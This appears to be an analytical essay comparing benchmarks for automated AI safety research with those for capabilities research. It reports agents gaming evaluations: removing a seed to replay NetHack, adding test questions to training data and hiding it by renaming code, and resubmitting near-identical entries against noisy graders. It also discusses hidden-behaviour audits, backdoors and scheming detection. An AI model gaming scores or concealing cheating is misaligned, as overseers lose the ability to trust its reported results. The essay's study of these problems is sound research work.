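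Repeated attempts can inflate a score even when they reveal no answers. If a developer submits 20 equally good agents to a test with a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will average about 5.6 points above their true level. In EdgeBench, an agent playing the computer game NetHack removed the fixed seed that made each game repeatable, then played 311 times to get an unusually good result by luck.

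A builder can limit the number of submissions, return rounded totals instead of case-by-case errors, and use different tasks for the final score. In ARC Prize's competition, for example, contestants see a live ranking based on the semi-private set, but the private set determines who wins.

Of these measures, a limit on submissions does the most both to slow the leak of answers and to reduce a developer's chances to learn whether a real change to its agent has worked. A benchmark builder worried about speeding up capabilities might therefore score each agent once and publish the result months later. But the delay would also hold back safety researchers who want to know whether their own agents are improving, and a small safety team may have no internal test to use in the meantime.

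## How well the automation of capabilities and safety research is measured

The value of a new test of safety research depends on what people can already measure. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found that current tests of AI research mainly cover software engineering. They wanted more tests of other steps, such as generating and choosing ideas. They also wanted more tests of tasks that may matter more for safety than for capabilities, such as interpretability and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

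### Counting the tests

For both kinds of research, the count includes published tests in which AI agents carry out a fixed set of AI research tasks and a stated rule turns their results into scores. It excludes one-off demonstrations, research in other sciences and benchmarks of how safely agents themselves behave. A test is a safety test if its tasks are about supervising AI systems, explaining what happens inside them, or finding and correcting their unwanted behaviour. All others are general tests. Few general tests are explicitly about capabilities research, but most of their tasks involve improving models' scores, speeding up their training or reproducing published results.

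*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists 15 general tests that fit this rule. It classes 12 as automatically checkable, and a language model grades the other three. The list omits some tests, such as FML-Bench, so the true total is higher.

At least seven safety tests from 2026 fit the same rule. Tan and colleagues built SAEScientist-Bench, and Chen and colleagues gave their agents ten alignment failures to correct. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on a problem about supervising strong models. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent looks for behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. The other three are about explaining circuits inside models: *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) and the study of circuit explainers described earlier.

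The count of seven is generous, because only SAEScientist-Bench and the study of circuit explainers clearly compare several models on the same tasks, as benchmarks normally do. Wen's and Chen's teams each ran their main experiments on a single Claude model, and *AuditBench* mainly compares the tools an investigating agent uses.

Other safety tests probably exist. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, the review of 80 benchmarks of agents' own safety and security, excludes 23 papers as out of scope. Some of those tested how well agents perform safety or security tasks, while others only extended an existing benchmark or examined whether a threat was plausible. The review therefore excluded at most 23 tests of safety or security work, and many of them may have been about computer security.

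### Tests of AI research in general

Three of the general tests are mentioned especially often. In RE-Bench, agents and human experts work on seven research-engineering problems under time limits. MLE-Bench uses 75 Kaggle competitions, so its users can compare an agent with the people who entered them. In PaperBench, agents replicate the experiments of 20 published machine-learning papers, and a language model grades the work against detailed rubrics. PaperBench also has a human baseline.

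Having human results for comparison is a big advantage, but each test has weaknesses. RE-Bench has only seven problems, so each one makes up a seventh of an agent's average. Kaggle competitions and published papers are public, and Chan and colleagues warn that this risks contamination. They also warn that results depend heavily on the scaffold, and that real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and requires people to coordinate. A high score therefore shows that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it still is.

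METR's time horizon is the best general measure of change over time, because METR has applied it to successive leading models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, cites it as an example of rigorous measurement based on human performance. When Chan and colleagues wrote, the best model could complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a skilled person 1 hour and 10 minutes. METR's headline figure uses a 50 per cent success rate, which gives a longer horizon. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

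Other measures have failed because the tests themselves contained errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* notes that several of the most cited agent benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent researchers checked them. Chan and colleagues' list of coding benchmarks includes SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the widely used "Verified" version had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

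In *PostTrainBench*, an agent has ten hours to improve a small model. Rank and colleagues found that more capable agents were better at cheating. Some added particular benchmark questions to the training data, and some tried to hide this by renaming parts of their code. As agents improve, the people running the benchmark have to search the agents' work more carefully to trust the scores. Human help can also affect a score. According to a note on the leaderboard, someone had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

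Most of these tests give a final score without showing where an agent went wrong. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) instead scores three abilities separately: framing a solution, carrying it out, and using feedback to decide what to do next. It concludes that current agents are closer to "engineering optimizers" than to independent researchers. They can find a practical direction and improve software within set limits, but they do not yet do all of a researcher's work. The full evaluation cost about $100,000, which few academic groups could afford to spend on every new model.

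### What the companies measure themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic can see how their own researchers use AI, which no public benchmark shows, but outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. Kirgis and colleagues give an example from each company. In a June 2026 post, *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic cited Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" coding sessions, as judged by a language model. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' safety and abilities doesn't mention this.

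These figures cover real work, so they avoid one of the main weaknesses of benchmarks. But outsiders can't inspect the sessions or check what the researchers would have done without AI. The tasks may also change over time. Claude's success rate will rise even if Claude doesn't improve if people learn what it does well and give it easier tasks, and the rate will understate its progress if they give it harder ones.

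Neither example separates safety work from capabilities work. Chan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether AI raises productivity more or less in safety teams than in other teams, and neither company appears to have published a comparison since. Anthropic has published detailed experiments on automated safety research, covered below, but these show what agents can do on chosen problems, not how much of Anthropic's safety work agents already do.

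### Research with no score to raise

All 15 general tests score results with a program or a rubric, but much research can't be scored that way. Some developers have therefore submitted AI-written papers to conferences. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, an AI system, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. This is weak evidence, because conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

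Developers can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper has a 15 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 80 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues tried another approach, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good but unpublished paper, then had researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

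They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, mostly by researchers connected with UK AISI, was about controlling a language model's "personas", the characters or styles it can take on. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it learned from. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, separate funds for GPUs and full web access.

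On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the graders gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU setups and running hundreds of experiments. They also reviewed the literature, and their early ideas resembled the human authors' initial ideas.

The agents failed mainly in judgement. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Their AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and noticed many of the faults the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

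Twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about failures expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix. That didn't happen, so even specialists underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

To check whether the mistakes came from the model or the scaffold, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. The model found a better dataset but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days, so it couldn't afford the larger experiments it needed.

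The evaluation used only two questions, and the graders, who were also its coauthors, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs. They have released the reviews and most of the other material so that readers can check their work. The team also could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 properly, because Anthropic deliberately limits its ability to do advanced AI research.

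Both questions are arguably closer to safety than to capabilities, although Kirgis and colleagues present the study as evidence about AI research in general. The personas project dealt partly with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes it behave badly in many other situations. The other project was about detecting unfamiliar data, which is a way to make a model more reliable. The study may therefore be the best evidence so far on whether agents can do open-ended safety research. But neither project aimed to make models more capable, so the study can't show whether agents are worse at open-ended safety research than at open-ended capabilities research.

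### Three tests of safety research

#### Finding features inside a model

SAEScientist-Bench tests a narrow but common interpretability task. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity inside a language model into many "features", some of which respond to a recognisable concept. Tan and colleagues give an agent one of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, and a list of 131,072 features from a Google model with nine billion parameters. The agent writes sample texts, checks which features respond, and submits the feature that seems to fit the concept best.

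Each submission gets three scores, and the overall score is their average. The first compares how highly the agent's feature ranks among all the features on texts that express the concept with how highly a reference feature ranks:

Rank = 100 × 2 × (reference rank) / (agent's rank + reference rank)

If the reference feature ranks tenth on average and the agent's ranks thirtieth, the agent scores 50. The second score measures whether the feature does not respond to texts that only look similar, such as an English article about Portuguese. The third measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model write more about the concept or in the requested form, as judged by another model.

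Tan and colleagues tested ten agents, with three runs each. The table shows the top three.

| | Rank | Telling texts apart | Changing the output | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |

The three agents are too close to rank, since Kimi K3's overall score varied by almost two points between runs. Its gap to the reference features is much clearer, at about 20 points overall, and only two of those points come from telling texts apart. The agents can find a feature that goes along with a concept, but they are much worse at finding one that affects what the model writes.

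Some of the reference features came from a public collection and others from a selection process with its own test texts, so they don't provide the usual human baseline of how well an expert would do with the agent's tools and instructions. The reference also gets a rank score of 100 by definition. Most of the concepts, such as tax filings and job advertisements, have little to do with safety, although the skill being tested could help someone looking for signs of deception.

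#### Supervising a stronger model

Wen and colleagues studied a problem that researchers expect to face when AI systems become smarter than the people supervising them. A weak model labels some data, with many mistakes, and the task is to train a stronger model on those labels so that it does better than its teacher. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (trained model's result − teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − teacher's result)

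Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 64.6 per cent accuracy has a PGR of 0.23, and one that gets it to 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on data about which chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

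The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The agents could also submit answers for scoring any number of times, and some tried different random starting points until one scored well. On mathematics problems, agents found that the most common answer was often correct, which let them skip the problem they were meant to solve. Wen and colleagues therefore used the mathematics and coding data only to check whether ideas carried over.

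One of the two ideas they checked worked on both those datasets, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the better ideas on a full-sized Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, but the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they didn't apply the idea well enough. For now, the 0.97 result applies only to small models and one dataset.

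Wen and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, a shortage of safety tests would both slow automated safety research and leave people uninformed about it.

#### Correcting ten alignment failures

The sycophancy task described earlier came from a larger experiment, in which Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten failures in small models, including deception, jailbreaks, invented facts and leaks of private information. For every failure, the best method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they almost always held in Petri, an automated audit in which a model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns.

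The human comparison covered seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best idea from the 28 researchers on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas in response to a score. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check for lost ability and scored above zero, so an agent needed only a small success to win.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods for each failure, while people supplied about four ideas. If all 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard errors above their true level, compared with one standard error for the best of four. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

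Low cost is a stronger argument for the agents. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960 in fees, less than the $1,200 a researcher would earn for spending eight hours on one idea, though GPUs would add to the agents' cost.

Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, in which monitoring found cheating. Anthropic's summary adds that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The title of the study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the paper's important qualifier "well-characterized". People already knew how to measure all ten failures. As *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out, nobody can directly measure how an advanced system would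 behave in situations too dangerous to try.

The two Anthropic studies also differ on whether giving each agent a different research direction helps. Wen and colleagues found that it led to faster progress and a better final score. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from different directions written by people, but they used a newer model and different problems, either of which could explain the difference. A test with more problems and several models might settle the question.

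### Safety tests with less certain answers

*AuditBench* covers work that is harder to reduce to training a model. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two training techniques and two levels of training to resist discovery. An agent questions a model, uses tools to look inside it and tries to identify the hidden behaviour.

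Because the behaviours were planted, the correct answer is known, which is rare in safety research. *AuditBench* reports that a tool can turn up useful evidence without helping the agent, because the agent may use the tool too little, mistake noise for evidence or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. These are failures of research judgement, and mistaking noise for evidence resembles the misread measurements in SAEScientist-Bench. It is uncertain whether planted behaviours are as hard to find as ones that arise by accident.

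The circuit tests rely on published research for their answers. In *The Story is Not the Science*, agents replicate ten well-known findings and also work on open-ended questions. For the replications, they receive the hypothesis and a possible method, so these tasks measure the ability to carry out research more than the ability to come up with ideas. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compares an agent's explanations with human ones on six circuits. The two often seem to agree, but the paper finds that this agreement can be misleading. Explanations vary between runs, and there is often no certain answer to check them against, so in this kind of research even a good human baseline may not show whether the agent is right.

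### How the two sides compare

| | General AI research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | At least 15, plus METR's time horizons | At least seven, of which two clearly compare several models |
| Who runs them | METR, universities and AI companies | Mainly Anthropic's researchers and academic groups |
| Human baselines | Timed experts, competition entrants and human task times | Two researchers for a week, ideas that people could not revise, or published answers |
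| Repeated over time | Yes, for METR's measure and *PostTrainBench* | No regular series found |
| Open to outside checks | Many tests are public, but company figures are not | Mostly public, but Anthropic's internal trials are not |

The automation of general AI research is clearly better measured than that of safety research. It has more tests and more human baselines, and above all, its tests have been repeated more often. Researchers can estimate roughly how fast agents have improved at software tasks, but not at safety research. SAEScientist-Bench appeared only in September 2026, and the two Anthropic studies set different problems, so their results don't show a trend.

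Safety research is at least as open as capabilities research. Tan, Wen and Chen's teams have all released their code, and *AuditBench* comes with its models, training data and scaffold. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, mostly in AI. About 20 had public code, but only about nine came with the random seeds or logs needed to repeat a run. The comparison is rough because the paper covers systems rather than benchmarks. Released code also matters less until somebody outside the original team uses it, and no outside team is known to have repeated either Anthropic study.

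Even so, the automation of capabilities research is not measured well. METR's tasks have become too easy to separate the leading models, one of the best-known coding benchmarks had faulty tests, and outsiders can't check companies' own figures. The 15 general tests also overlap, since in most of them an agent has to raise a known score. Adding another would do little to show whether an agent can choose a good question or recognise a dead end. Agents' weakness at these skills stopped them in the shadow evaluations, and general tests cover the skills almost as poorly as safety tests do.

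Even the difference in numbers is less dramatic than it looks. Kirgis et al. count Wen et al.'s experiment as general AI research, although Wen et al. describe it as alignment research. A safety team can also learn a lot from a general test such as MLE-Bench about whether an agent can run experiments reliably, though much less about whether the agent can detect that a model is only pretending to be safe.

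### Tracking both on one scale

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation, and three of them could show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research. The simplest is to test the same agents on both kinds of task and compare how fast they improve at each.

Scores can be misleading. Suppose agents go from 40 to 60 per cent on a set of capabilities tasks and from 40 to 50 per cent on a set of safety tasks. Safety may be falling behind, or the remaining safety tasks may be harder. Where there is data on how long the tasks take people, Chan and colleagues suggest also reporting time horizons, which have the same units for any kind of work. If the horizon for capabilities tasks rises from two hours to eight while the horizon for safety tasks rises from one hour to two, the capabilities horizon has doubled twice and the safety horizon once.

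That would require skilled people to do the safety tasks while someone records how long each task takes. None of the safety tests described here includes those times. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, having three researchers try each of 20 eight-hour tasks would cost $72,000, less than the full evaluation in *Beyond Final Scores*. Finding enough qualified people could be harder than finding the money. For tasks without a clear answer, someone would also have to judge whether each person had succeeded.

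The second proposal is to compare people, AI agents and teams of both on the same tasks. This would show whether people still contribute, which matters in safety research because a human reviewer may be the only check on a convincing mistake. But it is the most expensive of the three proposals, and its results are hard to compare from year to year because different people take part.

Staff surveys are the easiest way to measure this. A company could ask its safety researchers and the people who train its largest models how much AI speeds up each part of their work, then repeat the questions every few months. People may misjudge how much time they save, but a steady difference between the teams would still be informative if both made similar errors. The survey would need to ask separately about coding, choosing experiments and checking results. Otherwise, a safety team that writes a lot of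 code might report a large benefit even if AI gave it no help with the parts specific to safety.

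## Whether caution is what left safety automation poorly measured

Fear of spillover could explain why researchers have measured the automation of safety research less well than that of AI research in general. So could the difficulty of grading safety research, weaker demand for safety tests, a shortage of people to build them, or a belief that general tests are good enough. Several of these causes probably act together, but each should have some effect that the others don't.

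| If the main cause is | one would expect |
|---|---|
| Fear of spillover | Finished tests in private hands, builders who give spillover as the reason, and the fewest public tests where tasks most resemble ordinary AI engineering |
| Difficulty of grading | Public tests clustered where a program can score the work |
| Weak demand | Safety tests mostly about failures that also trouble commercial products |
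| Too few researchers | A shortage of every kind of safety benchmark, and few human baselines |
| General tests seeming good enough | Little interest in safety tests until the two kinds of score diverge |

### Which tests people have been willing to publish

No developer of a safety-research benchmark is known to have cited the risk of speeding up AI capabilities as a reason for withholding it, but a team that withheld one for that reason might well not say so. Published work is better evidence than this lack of known cases.

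Someone who fears speeding up capabilities should be most reluctant to publish a test of AI research in general, because nearly every skill it measures is useful for capabilities work. Yet METR published RE-Bench, and Open Philanthropy offered grants for benchmarks of AI research despite the risk of acceleration. Caution can't easily explain why people worried about AI risk supported the more dangerous kind of test first, unless the people who fear acceleration aren't the ones who build benchmarks.

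The same is true within safety research. Chen and colleagues released their benchmarks as well as their code. Anthropic says it published the software that runs the agents so that others can use it to align their own models, but developers could probably adapt it for capabilities research too.

Anthropic has been more restrictive with a test that involves no engineering. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models read two proposals for safety projects and predict which one experienced researchers preferred. It is not in the earlier count of safety tests because the models judge research instead of doing it. Only AI safety researchers can get the benchmark, and they must fill in a form. The announcement includes no reason for this restriction.

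Fear of spillover is a plausible reason for limiting access to safety researchers. It explains that limit slightly better than fear of contamination does, since safety researchers can leak test questions as easily as anyone else. The data might also help someone train a model to judge research ideas, which would be useful in capabilities research. But Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that people had presented in an Anthropic fellowship, and they may not want to publish material based on other people's unfinished ideas. The form also can't keep the data from all capabilities developers, because two of the three researchers work at Anthropic. The restriction on TASTE is therefore only weak evidence of caution.

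### Why safety research is harder to grade

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the UK AISI paper that warned about "fuzzy" tasks, contrasts them with "crisp" tasks such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on whether the answer is right. It argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment research than in capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can usually make repeated changes to raise a benchmark score, but alignment researchers can't safely wait to see whether a deployed model does serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the model they care about.

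They also have to combine many such results into one estimate of risk. Suppose ten studies look for signs that a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Each study clears an innocent model 90 per cent of the time and a scheming one 30 per cent. If the studies are independent, ten clean results are about 59,000 times as likely from an innocent model as from a scheming one. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work. The assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, every study will clear the model regardless. Ten clean results are then only about four times as likely from an innocent model as from a scheming one.

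The numbers are invented, but the UK AISI paper describes this problem. To grade an agent's risk estimate, a benchmark builder would need to know how likely the shared assumption is to fail, and experts don't know that either.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they judge whether an experiment was informative and whether an explanation fits the data, and further experiments can prove those judgments wrong. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can do little except think and argue.

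Capabilities research has a lot of number-go-up work and some normal science. Alignment research also has some number-go-up work, such as reducing sycophancy, but Carlsmith classifies much of alignment research as normal science and some as conceptual research. Conceptual research includes deciding which of the ways a future system might escape control deserve attention.

Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research is about as hard to evaluate as physics or biology, and perhaps as some parts of capabilities research. Its experiments run at computer speed and often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. The difficulty of grading is therefore a good explanation for why conceptual work lacks tests, but a weaker one for why ordinary experimental work does.

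Published safety tests cluster where grading is easy. Nearly all the tests counted earlier grade agents against a score, a planted behaviour or a published finding. Chen and colleagues give three reasons for studying well-known alignment failures, the first being that they are measurable, since many already had public benchmarks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the experiment on supervising stronger models as work on a hard oversight problem, but even that experiment used a numerical score that earlier researchers had devised. Tasks like these are the easiest to optimise for and the most like ordinary engineering, so a field worried about speeding up capabilities would have published them last.

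### Testing research taste

Researchers have recently tried to test "research taste", the judgement used to choose problems and experiments. Their attempts show that taste is much easier to test when the research aims to improve a numerical score.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, test it on eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI development. The model being tested designs the experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent does the programming, so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste by how little computing a researcher needs:

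relative taste = (computing the expert used to reach a score) / (computing the model used to reach the same score)

If the best human expert needs 20 GPU-hours of experiments to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model has twice the expert's taste. This method doesn't require anyone to judge whether an experiment was clever. It would also work for the sycophancy task, which has a score, but not for deciding whether sycophancy was the right problem to work on.

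Baig and colleagues had no such number, so they relied on human judgement. Ten safety researchers rated 135 proposals, four to each proposal. Before any discussion, their preferences agreed 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings, agreement rose to 68 per cent among the ratings they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent.

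The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The filtering also removed the proposals that experts disagreed about most, and good judgement may matter most for those.

Getting researchers to agree was probably a bigger obstacle than money. The rating and discussion were scheduled to take about 90 hours of researchers' time, which would cost $13,500 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

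A forum author tried to avoid needing raters by using published papers as the answer key. The author hid most of the experiments in four safety papers and had models guess them from each paper's main finding. Across all the models and attempts, the guesses covered all eight hidden claims in one paper but only two of seven in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as the stronger Fable 5 on all four papers when each model had 64 guesses. The test may therefore measure how predictable a paper is more than how good a model's judgement is. A model also gets no credit for a good experiment that the researchers didn't run.

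In capabilities research too, it is hard to grade how well a model judges which projects are worth doing. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project on taste in AI development, had models predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of a project's value. Grading problems therefore affect both safety and capabilities research, though capabilities researchers have many more tasks without these problems.

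### Three runs in which the score missed the point

Even an automatic score can be a poor guide to whether agents are doing good safety research. In an August 2026 LessWrong post, a safety team described three automated research runs. Each typically involved four to six Claude agents working for about 16 hours. The agents submitted a couple of hundred results in all, and a leaderboard ranked the results by their score on hidden data.

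In the simplest run, the agents had to teach a model invented combinations of ideas, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one from the others. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team then copied the agents' conversations partway through and asked the copies what they were working on. One agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor's. Another was optimising directly for the hidden score. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions, hoping for a lucky result.

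In another run, the agents tried to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) that would survive further training. The score reached its ceiling almost immediately, so the agents invented harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. The team called this by far the most successful of the three runs, and when it repeated the run, the agents behaved in much the same way. A benchmark that used the original score would not have measured any of this later progress.

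The most open-ended task was to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. A language model graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had found that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. They continued even after the team asked them to do good science. In a repeat with a different model and no such requests, the agents again focused on raising their scores. One did some real research after a restart, but stopped when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

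The team chose these runs as illustrations and relied only on its own opinion to judge which one succeeded. It also told the agents in advance what the blog post should conclude, which it thinks may have encouraged them to cheat. Three runs can't show how often scores are misleading, but they do show that poor research can score well and good research can score badly.

This problem also occurs outside safety research. A commenter described having Claude write a program that redraws images using polygons, allowing it 20 submissions. The last 13 used the same algorithm with different random seeds. A capabilities team can waste time this way too, but it will usually find out when its next model is no better. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that in alignment, people may discover the mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

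### A forecast of which research AI will speed up first

An author on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to estimate which areas of AI research automation would first make ten times faster. The author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven weighted factors, using a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 means easiest to automate. The safety areas averaged 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45.

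The table uses the forecaster's ratings to break down that difference of 1.24 by factor. Each factor's contribution is the difference between its two averages, times its weight, divided by the total weight of 8.6.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Less need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
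| More routine engineering than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Less risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

If feedback were as clear in safety research as it is in capabilities research, safety research's average would be about 6.39 and the lead would almost disappear. The forecaster also named feedback the most influential factor.

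The ratings are subjective, however. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and combined personal scores with those of three AI chatbots, giving the chatbots less weight. One commenter objected to the ratings for task length. As agents take on work that lasts weeks, developers will need weeks to find out whether a new agent is better, while many safety questions will still suit short experiments. The commenter later decided that this objection was about feedback instead. It would remove capabilities' lead by itself only if the feedback rating for capabilities fell from 7.5 to about 3.2, slightly below the rating for safety. That would be a very large change, especially since the commenter agreed that some capabilities areas, such as making training more efficient, don't have this problem.

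The forecast is also only indirect evidence about benchmarks, because it estimates how easily AI can speed up research, not why tests are scarce. Feedback in safety research may be poor partly because few people have built tests. The safety areas would get the same low ratings for feedback if caution had kept people from building them.

The forecaster's recommendations are more direct evidence about caution. The forecaster proposes a benchmark of automated safety research, but also warns that several of the proposals could accidentally speed up capabilities research. So at least one person who worried about this risk still wanted the benchmark.

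### Demand, expertise and general tests

Companies and regulators have stronger reasons to measure how well AI does AI research in general than how well it does safety research. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework sets a threshold at AI that helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could greatly accelerate AI development. Chan and colleagues expect voluntary commitments and laws to lead companies to report some details about automation. A company can probably meet these demands without finding out whether its agents are good at safety research.

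These frameworks exist partly because people fear that AI could speed up its own development, so that fear has also encouraged benchmarks of AI research.

Commercial incentives could also explain which safety problems Chen and colleagues chose to study. Several of them, such as invented facts, privacy leaks and hidden instructions in documents, annoy or endanger paying customers. But the list also included deception and power-seeking, and the commercial problems already had benchmarks, so the choice could reflect either commercial incentives or ease of grading.

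A general shortage of researchers is a less convincing explanation, because the field has produced dozens of benchmarks of how safely models behave. Experts' time may be scarcer. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. Another analysis of why safety benchmarks are scarce recommends that a builder have years of experience with the specific problem and consider what abilities a high score would require and what risks those abilities could bring. Scarce expertise would explain why safety tests have such weak human baselines.

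Outside testers are short of other resources too. One told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that testing models responsibly on unpublished software flaws would require buying information that can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. That is a computer security example, and tests of safety research don't usually need anything so expensive. Funding hasn't always been the obstacle. AISI says it knows of no earlier work on its proposed benchmark of research advice, even though it is openly inviting researchers to work on it.

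Some people may also have thought separate safety tests unnecessary. A commenter in Charlie Steiner's thread about capabilities benchmarks argued that tests of automated machine-learning research should be a good guide to when AI can automate large parts of safety research. This is reasonable for coding and running experiments but looks less so for judgement, since Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance on TASTE despite being among the best models on general agent benchmarks. Such results are recent, so until 2026 there was little evidence that general tests were missing something.

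### How much caution could explain

Caution could explain the whole difference in the earlier count only if about eight safety tests were missing because of it. The lack of public admissions doesn't rule out even this extreme possibility, because eight teams could easily have all kept quiet.

Caution could best explain the lack of benchmarks in areas where grading was never a problem. Public benchmarks for jailbreaks existed by 2024 and for deception by 2025, and RE-Bench had already provided a way to test research agents. Someone could have combined such benchmarks with this method well before Chen and colleagues did in August 2026. Fear of speeding up capabilities may have deterred a few people, but so may the quality of earlier agents, a lack of expert time, or the belief that general tests were enough.

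Caution doesn't explain other gaps. The safety tests lack good human baselines and nobody has run them regularly on new models, although several are already public. Rerunning a public test would do little to speed up capabilities, since developers already have the tasks. Caution also doesn't explain why the missing tests are mainly of judgement, where experts often disagree and a developer would find it hardest to optimize a model against a test.

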